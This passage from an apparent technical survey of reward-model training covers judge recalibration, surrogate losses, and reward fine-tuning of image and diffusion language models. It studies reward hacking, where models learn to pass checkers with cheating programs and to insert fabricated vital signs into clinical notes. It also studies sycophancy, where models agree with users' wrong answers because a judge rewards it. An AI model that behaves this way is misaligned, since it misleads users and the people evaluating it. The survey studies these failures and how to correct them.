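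The recalibration error is the variance of h − r over outputs drawn from ρ. If the reward changes gradually from r to h, each reward along the way has an optimal model. The coverage factor is the largest ratio, over all these models and all outputs, of the model's probability of an output to ρ's probability of the same output.

The proof has three steps:

1. The regret equals β · KL(π_r‖π_h), where π_r and π_h are the tilted distributions for r and h.
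2. With r_t = (1 − t)r + th, that divergence equals (1/β²) times the integral, from t = 0 to t = 1, of (1 − t) times the variance of h − r under the optimal model for r_t.
3. Each of these variances is at most the coverage factor times the variance under ρ. The integral of 1 − t is ½, which gives the bound.

In the toy case with β = 0.25, D appears in 5% of ordinary samples and in 88% of responses after training on the uncorrected judge, so the coverage factor is about 18. The judge looks accurate on ordinary samples because D is rare there, but training makes D common.

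The true reward is unknown, so nobody can compute the exact coverage factor. Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that h and r are both close to the original judge's score in two ways. Over the outputs of a model trained on the original judge, each one's difference from that score has a standard deviation of at most M. Between any two outputs, that difference varies by at most S.

The envelope distribution gives each output a probability proportional to the highest probability that training on any reward within these limits could give it. It has the lowest worst-case coverage factor, because any other distribution must give some output a smaller probability and so cover it less well.

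Let s be an output's probability under the model trained on the original judge. The envelope multiplies s by a weight and rescales, where

weight w(s) = 1 / ( s + (1 − s) exp(−σ/β) ), with σ = min( M/√(s(1 − s)), S ).

The weight is larger for outputs with smaller s, so the envelope starts from what optimisation would favour and then spreads the labels more evenly. Rejection sampling produces such outputs without further training:

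1. Train a model on the original judge.
2. Sample an output from this model and compute its probability s.
3. Keep the output with probability exp(−S/β) · w(s), and otherwise discard it and sample again.
4. Ask experts to label the outputs that remain.

The table applies this to the toy case with β = 1, M = 1 and S = 2, limits wide enough to include the true reward.

| | Ordinary samples | Model trained on the judge | Envelope |
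|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 31% | 28% |
| B | 25% | 35% | 29% |
| C | 10% | 14% | 20% |
| D | 5% | 19% | 23% |
| Chance that ten labels miss D | 60% | 12% | 7% |

The sampler keeps about 37% of its proposals here. At β = 0.25 it would keep roughly one in 760, because the maximum weight grows exponentially with S/β. Fine-tuning on the judge's score plus a bonus of β log w(s) would avoid discarding proposals. Dandapanthula and colleagues showed that the bonus works in small problems where they could calculate the envelope exactly, but have not demonstrated it on a neural language model.

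The theory's weakest point is its assumption that the judge is already close to the truth. Developers usually cannot verify this, and the assumption fails for badly wrong judges, which most need correction. The optimality result is also limited. The envelope minimises the worst-case coverage factor, but it does not necessarily minimise the product of that factor and the recalibration error, because the error also depends on ρ. It does minimise a looser bound that replaces the recalibration error with its largest possible value.

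The envelope saves many labels in a simplified problem with K equally overrated outputs that have a combined probability of ε under the reference model. Finding them all takes on the order of (K/ε) log K labels with ordinary sampling and K log K with the envelope. No labelling distribution can improve on the envelope by more than a constant factor.

### Clinical notes and sycophancy

Five of the paper's six authors list Abridge AI, a clinical-notes company, as an affiliation, and the main experiment is about such notes. Qwen3-4B wrote notes from transcripts of medical visits, and a Qwen3-8B judge scored them for completeness. The judge rewarded notes for including vital signs, even invented ones. In one visit, the doctor said only that the patient's vital signs looked normal, but the note gave exact figures for blood pressure, heart rate and other signs. The judge gave it 18 out of 18 points.

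For each labelling method, GPT-5.6 Terra provided the "true" scores for eight notes, and GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the judge's rubric in response. Dandapanthula and colleagues then trained the note-writer with DPO on the revised judge's preferences. The table gives results after 64 updates, pooled over three runs. A severe fabrication is a note with at least three invented vital-sign values.

| Source of the eight labelled notes | Severe fabrications in 192 notes | Quality (0 to 1) |
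|---|---|---|
| Ordinary samples | 29 | 0.589 |
| Envelope, aiming to keep 80% of proposals | 4 | 0.666 |
| Envelope, aiming to keep 50% of proposals | 11 | 0.630 |
| Model trained on the original judge | 1 | 0.680 |

Before training, the model made severe fabrications in 1.6% of notes and had a quality score of 0.651. After 128 updates, the fabrication rate was 19.8% with labels on ordinary samples and 1.0% with the 80% envelope. The rate was clearly lower with the envelope, but the size of the difference is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 41 percentage points.

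The last row of the table suggests that the envelope's reweighting was unnecessary here. Samples from the judge-trained model did at least as well, and 17 of its 24 labelled notes matched those from the 80% envelope. Most of the benefit came from looking at what training on the judge would produce.

In one run, the rubric based on ordinary samples also warned against inventing vital signs, so ordinary samples do not always miss the error. Across the runs, rubrics from ordinary samples reduced or capped the score of a note with such inventions, while rubrics from envelope samples gave it the minimum. The labelled notes therefore affected both whether the rewritten rubric penalized an error and how severely. GPT-5.6 Terra also supplied the quality scores and fabrication counts, so the experiment measures agreement with another language model, not with physicians.

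The sycophancy test has no editor and avoids the uncertainties of training. Qwen3.8-27B chose between the right answer to a trivia question and a wrong one that the user believed, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Because there were only two answers, Dandapanthula and colleagues could calculate the tilted distribution exactly. Optimising against the judge at β = 0.25 raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%.

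With 256 labels on ordinary samples, the error rate was still 33.5%. It was 4.8% with labels on the judge-trained model's samples and 2.1% with envelope labels. Obtaining all 116 distinct labels took an average of 450 draws from the envelope, 1,055 from the judge-trained model and more than 14,000 from the original model.

The envelope has a clearer advantage when a judge overrates several outputs by different amounts. In a simulation with four bad outputs, the judge-trained model concentrated on the most overrated one. Labeling that model's samples corrected this error but barely reduced the regret, while 64 envelope labels removed nearly all of it.

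### Labels during training

Experts can also audit responses during training. Moya and colleagues propose an update that lowers the probability of errors the audits find. Before applying it, they remove the part that would change the total probability of acceptance. If the checker accepts every correct response, any probability the update takes from accepted errors then goes to correct responses. In the toy case, the update would move probability from D to B and C.

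On the digit-replacement task, GRPO alone left only 2.2% of responses correct. Auditing every accepted response raised correctness to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. The errors in this task all came from the same shortcut, so a few audits were informative about the rest. Scattered programming bugs would probably require more audits. The mathematical guarantee assumes that audits cover all the model's errors, although the experiment worked without full coverage.

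### What a surrogate loss changes

The clipped loss in PPO and GRPO is the most familiar surrogate loss. For each token, let ratio be its new probability divided by its old one, and let A be its advantage. The optimiser maximises

min( ratio · A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where clip limits the ratio to the stated range. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token has an old probability of 10%. If its advantage is positive, the loss gives no further reason to raise the token's probability once it passes 12%. If the advantage is negative, the incentive to lower it stops at 8%. At the old probabilities, the gradient matches the policy gradient. Outside the range, the loss ignores possible gains in expected reward.

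Other surrogate losses change how much each prompt counts. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) multiplies each prompt's gradient ∇p by p^(−γ), where p is the model's probability of success on that prompt. γ = 0 gives ordinary RL, and γ = 1 gives the log p objective that MaxRL approximates. Higher values put still more weight on hard prompts.

With N samples per prompt, Zheng's method maximises a weighted sum of pass@1 to pass@N, with weights that depend on a parameter γ. The first three weights are 1, ½ and ⅓ for γ = 1, and 1, ¼ and ⅛ for γ = 0.5. For γ = 2, all the weights are 1. The method averages ∇log π over the K successful samples and multiplies the average by a scale that depends on K, which gives an unbiased estimate of the objective's gradient. The table gives the scale for groups of 16 samples.

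| Successes in 16 samples | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 1 | 8.5 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A high γ makes the updates noisier because it gives a single lucky success a large influence. Zheng therefore argues that the objective closest to log p is not always best. The right γ depends on which measure developers care about, how readily each prompt's success rate changes, and how much noise developers can tolerate. The paper proposes estimating these from recent samples and using them to choose γ. Its argument is mathematical, and it reports no training runs to show how much the choice matters.

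Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, adjust the same balance through k. They replace expected reward with pass@k and keep the KL penalty. The derivative of pass@k with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1), so a small increase in the success rate is worth little on a prompt the model almost always solves. They prove that the optimum is still a tilted distribution, but each prompt has its own KL weight:

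β for the prompt = β / ( k(1 − p*)^(k−1) ),

where p* is the success probability at the optimum. Summing the tilted distribution over successful responses gives an equation for p* that depends only on β, k and the reference model's success rate. The table solves it for two prompts with β = 0.5.

| Success rate of the reference model | Optimum with k = 1 | Optimum with k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.5% | 90.1% |
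| 5% | 28% | 34% |

With k = 4, training leaves the easy prompt almost unchanged and concentrates more on the hard one. Developers can therefore estimate each prompt's starting success rate once, use it to adjust the prompt's β or rescale its reward, and then train with an ordinary algorithm, without generating k new responses at every update.

Matrenok and colleagues trained OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT and Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems and tested them on AIME 2026. Training with k = 1 usually gave the largest gains when the models had one attempt per problem, while training with k = 2 or 4 did better when they had many. On validation problems, the version that samples one new response per prompt roughly matched PKPO, a specialised pass@k method that needs at least k responses per prompt. The trade-off was similar in code experiments, where the reward was the share of tests passed.

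The method limits narrowing by shifting training effort between prompts. At the optimum, the successful answers to each prompt keep their original proportions relative to one another, as in ordinary KL-penalised training.

A better surrogate loss does not correct a wrong reward. D still counts as a success in every p, K and pass@k above, and extra weight on hard prompts can make such errors worse. If the only responses that pass on the 5% prompt are cheats, training with k = 4 raises their probability to 34% instead of 28%. In the coding experiment from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, there were groups where every passing program was a false pass. With γ = 2, a single false pass in a group of 16 would get 136 times the weight it gets in ordinary RL.

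## Rewards and target distributions in image and other diffusion models

A policy gradient requires the gradient of log π(y), which a language model that generates text from left to right can compute token by token. Most image generators have no equivalent that is easy to compute, so researchers have looked for other ways to train them on rewards. Some of these methods fit the model to a target distribution instead of directly raising a score.

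### From noise to an image

A diffusion or flow model learns to undo noise. In pretraining, a developer mixes a clean image x0 with random noise ε:

x_t = (1 − t) · x0 + t · ε,

where t runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The network sees x_t and learns to predict ε − x0, the direction from the image to the noise. To generate an image, a sampler starts from pure noise and takes a few dozen small steps against the predicted direction. The probability of the finished image depends on how much these steps together stretch or compress the space around it. If the steps are random, it depends on every path that could have led to the image. An exact calculation costs too much to repeat for every training sample, so developers can't simply put log π(y) into a policy gradient.

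In a simple example, each image is a single pixel, which is dark (−1) or light (+1) equally often. At t = 0.5, a noisy value of 0 is equally likely to have come from either. A light original would imply a direction of −2 and a dark one +2, so the best prediction is their average, 0. If light pixels earn a reward of 1 and dark pixels 0, training has to make this prediction negative, because the sampler moves against it. The three main methods differ in how negative they make it.

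### Three ways to train on a reward

Flow-GRPO (2025) applies GRPO to the sampling steps. The usual sampler for flow models is deterministic, so the same starting noise always gives the same image. Flow-GRPO adds fresh noise at every step and adjusts the step's direction to compensate. Each step is then a draw from a normal distribution with a known mean and variance, which makes its log-probability easy to compute. Flow-GRPO assigns the finished image's advantage to every step. In the pixel example, this makes steps that led to a light pixel more likely. Unless a penalty limits the change, the model moves towards producing only light pixels.

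Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, object that this approach rules out faster samplers and requires storing the whole path to each image. Their method needs only finished images and rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It adds new noise to each image, as in pretraining, and minimises

r · ‖v − (ε − x0)‖² + (1 − r) · ‖(2v_old − v) − (ε − x0)‖².

Here v is the model's prediction, and v_old is the prediction of a slowly updated copy that generates the images. The formula uses a strength setting of 1. The first term pulls v towards the directions of high-reward images. The second pulls v's mirror image around v_old towards the directions of low-reward images, which pushes v away from them. At the grey pixel, where v_old is 0, both terms are smallest when v is −2, the prediction of a model that always produces light pixels.

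When Zheng and colleagues removed the push, rewards collapsed almost immediately, even though fine-tuning only on successes is a strong baseline for language models. If r is treated as the probability of success, the images in the pull term follow the copy's distribution conditioned on success. That distribution changes as the copy changes, so the loss doesn't specify how common light pixels should become.

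Adjoint Matching trains towards a fixed target, the tilted distribution of KL-penalised training. It treats sampling as a control problem in which the model adds a small correction to each step of the pretrained sampler. The objective is the reward of the finished image minus half the total squared size of the corrections, which is equivalent to reward with a KL penalty. At the optimum, each correction follows the gradient of the expected future value with respect to the noisy image. Adjoint Matching estimates that gradient by differentiating the reward and solving a second equation backwards along the stored sampling path. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) notes that the tilted target can be restrictive and that the backward equation is computationally demanding for large models.

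Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforce Adjoint Matching*, avoid the backward equation by proving that, at the optimum, the reward changes how likely each clean image is but not how noise turns a given clean image into noisy ones. The optimal model is therefore the one that ordinary pretraining would produce if its training images came from the tilted distribution. With β = 1, the pixel is light in that distribution with probability e/(1 + e), or 73%. The best prediction at the grey pixel is then 0.73 × (−2) + 0.27 × 2 = −0.92. This target would not become more extreme with further training, so the model is fitted to a distribution, which the reward determines.

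Nobody has a supply of images from the tilted distribution. Reinforce Adjoint Matching (RAM) draws images from the current model, adds noise as in pretraining, and moves the model's prediction v towards

v_ref + r(x0) · [ (ε − x0) − v ],

where v_ref is the pretrained model's prediction and r is the reward divided by β. In the pixel example, the first update has a target of −2 for each light image and 0 for each dark one. Their average is −1, close to the exact answer of −0.92. RAM needs no reward gradients, and it can add noise to one scored image several times to get several training examples.

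The small discrepancy arises because RAM leaves out the part of the gradient that accounts for the penalty on future corrections. For images, estimates of this part are too noisy or take too much compute. RAM's solution matches the tilted distribution exactly only in special cases, and otherwise to first order in the reward. The image experiments also divide rewards by their standard deviation in the current batch, so the effective β can change during training.

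### Image quality under a single reward

Bergmeister and colleagues compared the methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image model with 2.5 billion parameters. They trained separate models on GenEval, which checks whether the requested objects, colours and positions appear, and on a score for legible text. To detect reward hacking, they also measured ImageReward, a learned preference score, on unrelated prompts.

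| Method | GenEval | Its ImageReward | Text score | Its ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No post-training | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.95 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.96 | −0.97 |
| RAM | 0.97 | 1.19 | 0.97 | 0.44 |

RAM reached Flow-GRPO's best scores in about a fiftieth of the training steps, with similar computation per step. On GenEval, it also improved image quality. On text rendering, its ImageReward fell by almost half, so fitting a target distribution did not protect image quality when the reward measured only legibility. Flow-GRPO kept better image quality on this task but had a lower text score. Bergmeister and colleagues report that stopping RAM earlier or giving the reward less weight also moves it towards better image quality and a lower text score.

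DiffusionNFT's poor quality scores are probably due more to training on a single reward than to its update rule. When Zheng and colleagues trained one model on five rewards, it scored 0.94 on GenEval, 0.91 on text and 1.49 on ImageReward, which was not one of the five.

In the DiffusionNFT paper's own single-reward tests, the method was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO and raised the GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98. The starting score is low because the model ran without classifier-free guidance, a sampling technique that strengthens the influence of the prompt. With guidance, the same model scored 0.63 before post-training.

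### Repairing a collapsed style

Image models trained on a reward often produce nearly the same picture for every starting noise. Bao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *ReNFT*, found that when DiffusionNFT models were prompted for a certain number of objects, they placed them on plain white backgrounds, which makes the objects easier to count. Models trained on PickScore, a learned preference score, tended to produce images with a similar colour tone and a single female subject.

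ReNFT repairs such a model without adding a reward for diversity. It generates two images from the same prompt and noise. For the first, every third step uses the original model from before reward training. For the second, every third step uses the collapsed model with an empty prompt, which exposes the style it adds unprompted. The original reward ranks the two images, and the DiffusionNFT update moves the model towards the higher-ranked image and away from the other. For PickScore, at least half of the images to imitate must be generated the first way.

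The table compares 50 steps of repair with 50 more steps of DiffusionNFT from the same checkpoint. Diversity is the average perceptual distance (DreamSim) between images for the same prompt.

| Model | PickScore | Diversity | GenEval | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.73 | 0.242 | 0.654 | 0.339 |
| DiffusionNFT | 23.51 | 0.119 | 0.946 | 0.149 |
| ReNFT | 23.26 | 0.189 | 0.937 | 0.231 |

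With PickScore and GenEval as rewards, ReNFT kept about 99% of DiffusionNFT's score and raised diversity by 59% and 55%, respectively. But the original model already reaches 92% of DiffusionNFT's PickScore, so it is more informative to measure the improvement over that model. ReNFT kept 86% of the improvement on PickScore and 97% on GenEval, and recovered 57% and 43% of the lost diversity. These shares are approximate because Bao and colleagues used guidance for the original model but not for the other two. All runs used the same random seed, so the results don't show how much scores vary between seeds.

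The recovery suggests that reward training had made the other styles rare without erasing them, since the repair used no outside images. But on PickScore, diversity peaked after about 35 steps and then gradually declined as the score rose again, because the repair still used the same reward to pick winners, and that reward favors a narrow style.

### Mixing several weak proxies

A developer may have several scores that are easy to compute but unreliable on their own, and a few judgements of true quality that are harder to obtain. *Steered Not Stirred* (Sargood, Gallup and colleagues, 2026) presents MARTINI, a method that uses the judgements to learn how to combine the scores. It fits a formula or small network to the judgements, which can be scores or rankings, then uses the combined score to steer sampling towards the tilted distribution without retraining the generator.

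In the four-program example, the checker scores A, B, C and D as 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the judge that rewards tidy code scores them as 0, 1, 1 and 2. The cheating program D scores at least as high as the correct programs B and C on both proxies, so any mix with positive weights ranks it first or tied for first. Twice the checker's score minus the judge's score gives 0, 1, 1 and 0, which is the true reward. MARTINI allows negative weights for this reason.

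The method can find those weights only if someone labels D. If the labelled outputs include only A, B and C, any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly, including all the weight on the judge. Sargood and colleagues draw their labelled outputs from the original model, which in the toy case rarely produces D.

No mix can distinguish outputs that have the same scores on every proxy. With the checker alone, the best estimate of true quality is 0.875 for every passing program, because seven in eight are correct. A mean squared error of 0.044 remains, however many labels the developer buys. Sargood and colleagues prove that this error also limits how closely the result can match the true tilted distribution. They use β for the inverse of the KL weight. In the convention used here, their formula for large β is

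KL(true target‖target from the mix) ≈ mean squared error / (2β²),

after matching the average values of the two rewards. Better prediction of the true reward therefore gives a better target when optimisation is weak. The approximation does not cover strong optimisation, where errors on rare outputs can dominate. The paper reports closer matches to the true target in language generation and in matching images to text, and more accurate predictions of how small molecules bind to proteins.

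A single proxy can be enough if it is accurate on the outputs that training reaches. In *Reinforcement learning amortizes transition-state physics into one-step flow models*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a flow model called Trèfle to propose transition states, the short-lived arrangements of atoms at the top of a reaction's energy barrier. Density functional theory (DFT), a standard quantum-chemical method, can check a proposal but is too slow to score every training sample. So they tested seven faster methods against DFT on structures near transition states and used some of the best as rewards in a pull-and-push update.

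Independent DFT calculations showed smaller force and energy errors after training with each of the three proxies. In 85 reaction pathways not used in training, the share of attempts that led to the intended transition state rose from 28% to 50%. These gains are more convincing than a rise in the proxy itself, because DFT did not supply the reward.

### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with a fully masked response and fills in several positions at each step, in a flexible order. The network gives a probability for each token it reveals, but the probability of the finished response is a sum over every order in which the model could have revealed its tokens. Reward methods for these models therefore approximate that sum or work on individual steps.

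Distribution Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO) minimises the forward KL divergence to the tilted distribution. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization*, sample responses from a recent copy of the model and weight each one by its probability under the tilted distribution divided by its probability under the copy. They then rescale the weights within each group. The model learns to fill in masked tokens of these responses, as in pretraining, but responses with higher weights count more.

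With small groups, this procedure can reinforce failures. If all four samples from the toy model are the faulty program A, each has a rescaled weight of 1, and training makes A more likely. Subtracting a baseline of 1 from each weight makes the update zero. On Sudoku puzzles, DMPO did not improve without such a baseline.

DMPO improved LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model, mostly on puzzles. The table gives accuracy for responses of up to 256 tokens. In Countdown, the model must write an arithmetic expression that equals a target number.

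| Task | Before | Best competing method | DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.8% | 81.7% | 82.4% |
| MATH-500 | 35.0% | 38.0% | 38.2% |
| Countdown | 14.5% | 67.2% | 80.9% |
| Sudoku | 6.1% | 24.2% | 63.8% |

The Sudoku result depended heavily on the starting model. From two other versions of LLaDA, DMPO reached only about 25%.

In *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL*, Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui (2026) argue that reward training narrows the range of orders in which a model fills in its answers. The reward depends only on the finished response, so it doesn't favor one order over another. But an order that happens to appear more often early in training gets more positive updates and becomes even more common. They call this trajectory locking. It can reduce the variety of answers, but doesn't always, because many orders can lead to the same answer.

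Their method, TraFL, uses trajectory balance with a small network that learns the normalising constant for each prompt. They argue that DMPO's normalisation over a single group of samples can cause the same narrowing. The learned constant may matter less than they suggest, since replacing a similar network's output with random numbers did no harm in the GFlowRL experiments. TraFL also averages its estimated log-probabilities over tokens, which sharpens the target just as FlowRL's division by length does.

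TraFL improved pass@5 over LLaDA in all eight combinations of benchmark and response length, by an average of 2.0 points. On LiveCodeBench, a set of 880 programming problems, it raised pass@5 from 53.8% to 62.6% with short responses and from 61.4% to 66.3% with longer ones. On MATH-500, a language-model judge rated the methods in TraFL's correct answers as more varied for 12.4% of problems and those in LLaDA's as more varied for 5.1%, with the rest tied. Part of this difference may come from TraFL having more correct answers, since a larger set can contain more methods.

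PACT, a newer method introduced by Singh and Belilovsky (2026) in *RL Post-Training Diffusion Language Models Along Their Own Generation Paths*, applies the tilted target to each step. The paper defines h(x) as the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's completions of a partial response x. The ideal model multiplies the reference probability of each step from x to x′ by h(x′)/h(x). For the toy model with β = 1, the factor for opening with a lookup table is 2.72/1.69 = 1.61, which raises that step's probability from 15% to 24%. With 0/1 rewards, as β approaches zero, the factor approaches the ratio of success probabilities used to condition a single choice on success. In practice, PACT trains a small network to predict average reward instead of h, because average reward is easier to estimate.

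The table, from Singh and Belilovsky, gives accuracy on LLaDA with responses of up to 256 tokens. AGRPO, MAPG and RSPO maximise reward, while DMPO, DTM and PACT fit a tilted target distribution.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Countdown | Sudoku | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No post-training | 79.2 | 32.4 | 24.2 | 26.9 | 40.7 |
| AGRPO | 85.1 | 37.2 | 42.2 | 83.2 | 61.9 |
| MAPG | 85.9 | 42.2 | 71.4 | 94.9 | 73.6 |
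| RSPO | 82.6 | 42.1 | 78.8 | 92.1 | 73.9 |
| DMPO | 85.2 | 38.6 | 76.6 | 42.4 | 60.7 |
| DTM | 81.6 | 36.0 | 81.3 | 99.2 | 74.5 |
| PACT | 89.1 | 44.4 | 79.9 | 99.5 | 78.2 |

PACT has the best average, but the two families' scores overlap, and both include methods that average only about 61%. Scores differ more within each family than between the best method of each. Singh and Belilovsky reran AGRPO and DMPO but took the MAPG, RSPO and DTM scores from other papers, so small gaps are weak evidence that one method is better than another. Their AGRPO score on Countdown is far below the 79.7% in the latest version of the AGRPO paper.

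In a separate test on GSM8K, they ran their own implementation of TraFL with three values of β. TraFL's best run peaked at 83.4% within 300 steps and then declined, while PACT reached 89.1%. Both methods target a tilted distribution defined by the same reward, so the difference must come from how the methods approach that distribution. TraFL estimates the probability of a whole response from a few random maskings, while PACT uses the exact probabilities of the tokens revealed at each step.
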